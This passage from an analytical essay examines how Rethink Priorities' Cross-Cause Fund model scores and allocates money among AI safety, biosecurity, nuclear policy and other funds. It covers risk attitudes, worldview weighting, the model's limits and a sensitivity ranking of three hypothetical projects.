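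Rethink Priorities then converts those simulated effects into scores using several worldviews (14 at launch). Each worldview is a set of positions on moral and factual questions, including how much an extra year of life counts compared with a rise in income, and how to treat risk. Each is weighted by how plausible it is.

According to Rethink Priorities, each worldview also has two factors for each of six periods, ranging from 0, which leaves the period out, to 1, which counts it in full. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade, or for a future smaller than the model assumes. The cluelessness factor allows for the chance that best guesses about whether the effects are good or bad are arbitrary. At launch, a single time discount covered both, and Duffy conceded that it didn't separate cluelessness well from the view that only some people's interests count. In that version, five of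 the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the weight, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

These factors apply to periods, so they are the same for every fund. A funder who thinks the long-run effects of biosecurity are clearly good but those of AI safety are hopelessly unclear can't express that view by changing the factors. Reducing the weight on the distant future counts against all three catastrophe funds. The factors are also never negative, so they can't turn a good effect into a bad one.

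For a donor who maximises expected value, a weighting factor changes little unless it is almost exactly zero. *How the Donor Compass model works*, Rethink Priorities' guide to the tool that lets donors try their own assumptions, gives an example with a weight of 0.1 on the period beyond 500 years. With that weight, the biosecurity fund scores about 10³¹ and GiveWell's global health fund about 20,000. The weight would have to fall to around 2 × 10⁻²⁸ before GiveWell's fund came close.

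### What the published scores imply about harm

The same example includes scores for all three catastrophe funds. It uses data from March 2026 and a single made-up worldview, so it doesn't show the fund's current allocation, but it shows how much the attitude to risk matters. In units of 10³⁰, the scores are:

| Fund | Expected value | Sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 11.2 | −0.5 |
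| Nuclear policy | 11.1 | −0.5 |
| AI | 1.1 | −27.1 |

The second column discounts the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes and ignores the top 0.1%. All three scores then become negative, and the AI fund's is about 52 times as bad as the others. This is probably because the rule removes the largest benefits and leaves every harm in place. Rethink Priorities explains that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful under this rule, but that can't fully explain the AI fund's score, because its loss in the second column is about 25 times its gain in the first.

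Of the three hypothetical projects, A prevents a catastrophe in about 1.4 of every 10,000 cases and causes one in 0.3. If the funder counts only catastrophes actually prevented or caused, the rule gives no weight to the cases in which A prevents one, because they are the very best outcomes, but full weight to the cases in which it causes one. A's score falls from 1.1 to about −0.3 bp, B's to −0.03 and C's to −0.05. The ranking now depends only on how much harm each project might do, although the evidence about them has not changed.

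If the funder counts a change in probability as the outcome, the same rule has little effect. A's 4 bp outcome happens 35% of the time, so most of those cases fall below the top 2.5%. A then scores about 1.04 bp, B 0.90 and C 1.26. A funder who distrusts extravagant promises should therefore first decide what counts as an outcome.

The AI fund's positive score is also much more fragile than the other two. If a donor takes a weighted average of the two columns, the AI fund's average becomes negative when the sceptical view has a weight of only 4%, compared with about 96% for the biosecurity and nuclear funds. The AI fund's expected value is the small difference between very large possible gains and very large possible losses, so it is sensitive to simulation noise as well as to the inputs.

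Another setting, the "Downside Critical" profile in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, increases the weight on harm directly by multiplying harmful outcomes by five. This is equivalent to setting the harm weight k to 5, which is enough to make A worse than no project. Another profile combines this multiplier with scepticism about the best outcomes. Rethink Priorities uses only some of its profiles in its current advice, so a donor who cares about harm should check which ones a recommendation uses.

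### From scores to a portfolio

After every fund has been scored under every worldview, the model divides the money in steps of $2 million. Each step goes to the funds with the best combined scores, and a fund that receives money becomes less attractive for the next step. In the worked example, which uses steps of $10 million, a donor who maximises expected value gives the first $10 million to biosecurity. The same donor with $100 million gives $60 million to biosecurity, $40 million to nuclear policy and nothing to AI.

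The method of combining worldviews can matter as much as the scores. Suppose a donor gives 80% weight to scepticism about the best outcomes and 20% to expected value. If the donor divides $10 million by those weights and gives each share to the option that ranks highest under that view, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets all $10 million, because a fifth of its expected-value score of 10³¹ is still far larger than GiveWell's weighted score. Rethink Priorities runs six such methods and takes a weighted average of their allocations.

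The model accounts separately for AI's effect on other causes. At launch, it cut the score of every fund outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for an AI catastrophe or for changes that would make the fund's work irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said he chose the figure by asking several people informally and then using his own judgement. A forum user doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare, given the progress of AI. Davis replied that even a 90% discount wouldn't change that share much. It would send little more to AI safety and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, probably because it would also apply to biosecurity and nuclear work.

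The published example is consistent with that reply. The biosecurity fund scores about ten times as much as the AI fund, so cutting its score by 40% still leaves it with about six times the AI fund's score, and cutting it by 90% leaves the two almost level. Davis also said that biosecurity and nuclear work might deserve their own discounts, partly because some of the worst AI outcomes would involve biological weapons. Protective equipment would help against those too. In the current version, each fund can have its own multiplier.

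The home page of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* shows the current percentages, which change as staff update the model. Rethink Priorities warns there that it is less confident in the split among the three catastrophe funds than in the rest of the allocation.

### Limits of the model

The lower confidence comes mainly from uncertainty about how existential risk divides among AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities lists this division first among its uncertain inputs and says that small changes to it can shift a significant part of the allocation. It is also unsure how much particular projects can reduce each risk. A single model at least makes the shares add up to 100%, which separate reports don't, but it can't determine what each share should be.

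Another limit is that the model gives each fund a factor that falls as money comes in, but this factor doesn't reflect why the next dollar does less. If the next $100 million given to A is only half as likely to have any effect, it removes 0.55 bp in expectation and has a 7.5% chance of doing harm. If the chance of an effect instead stays at 50%, but the chance that an effect is good falls from 70% to about 52%, the expected reduction is still 0.55 bp, while the chance of harm is 24%. Both cases would get a factor of 0.5, even though a funder who counts harm twice values the first at 0.4 bp and the second at 0.07 bp.

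If the odds got still worse in the second version, further grants would raise risk. The model cannot represent this, because a fund stops receiving money once its factor reaches zero. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges this limitation. The limitation probably matters more for AI safety and policy work than for masks, because each extra campaign or published method can change how companies and governments behave.

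Grants can also damage one another. Rethink Priorities says that one bad action in policy can hurt everyone else working on the same law, and thinks this concern may be most relevant to AI, where many groups lobby in the same few countries. The model doesn't fully capture such effects. It also doesn't yet include a project's indirect or later results, which Rethink Priorities calls flow-through effects. Many of the harms in AI safety, including a faster race and false reassurance, are of this kind.

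The recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round followed the same split but distributed just over $700,000. A donor with only that sum who trusted the model would do better to give it all to the highest-scoring fund. Rethink Priorities defends its approach by treating each gift as part of a very large joint donation. That makes sense if other donors supply the rest in similar proportions. If most of them favour AI, the best place for the next $700,000 could be elsewhere.

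### Ranking A, B and C

The three hypothetical projects share an outcome, a period and a comparator (no project), so they can be ranked fairly. C dominates A on the original figures, so a funder who can get restricted release only has to consider B and C.

The table changes one assumption at a time. B's effects are assumed to be proportional to pandemic risk, and those of A and C to AI risk.

| Change | A | B | C | Order |
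|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 bp | 0.925 bp | 1.3 bp | C, A, B |
| Pandemic risk is 50% higher | 1.1 bp | 1.39 bp | 1.3 bp | B, C, A |
| AI risk is 20% lower | 0.88 bp | 0.925 bp | 1.04 bp | C, B, A |
| Only 60% of A's effects are good | 0.8 bp | 0.925 bp | 1.3 bp | C, B, A |
| Restricted release cuts C's chance of any effect to 40% | 1.1 bp | 0.925 bp | 1.04 bp | A, C, B |
| Harm counts five times as much as benefit | −0.1 bp | 0.825 bp | 1.1 bp | C, B, A |

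The choice between fields depends heavily on the baseline risks. B overtakes A if pandemic risk is 19% higher than the evaluator assumed, and overtakes C if it is 41% higher. A forecaster who put pandemic risk at 1% could hardly rule out 1.4%, and few would claim to know AI risk to within 20%. These figures are therefore too weak to rank either AI safety or biosecurity firmly above the other.

A small error in estimating speed-up could also erase A's lead over B. At 0.27 bp per day of speed-up, the lead disappears if the evaluator has overlooked an average speed-up of about 15 hours. C's larger lead over B disappears at about 33 hours. No grantmaker can estimate a project's effect precisely enough to rule out errors of this size.

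A funder could make the same mistake in reverse by searching one option for harm more closely than the other. If harm counts twice as much as benefit, B is worth 0.9 bp and A 0.8, so a cautious funder chooses B. Suppose B has been examined less closely than A, and a second look finds that its bad outcome would add 5 bp of risk rather than 1, perhaps because the team plans to publish a dangerous method. B then falls to 0.7 bp, and A is ahead again.

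C ranks first or second in every row, and its advantage over A is easier to check than any comparison between fields. The funder can ask safety researchers whether restricted release would stop them from using the results. This takes little effort, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely a pandemic is. C costs $90 million and B costs $100 million, so a funder who has $190 million and is willing to pay more than about $108 million per basis point can fund both and doesn't need to decide which ranks higher.
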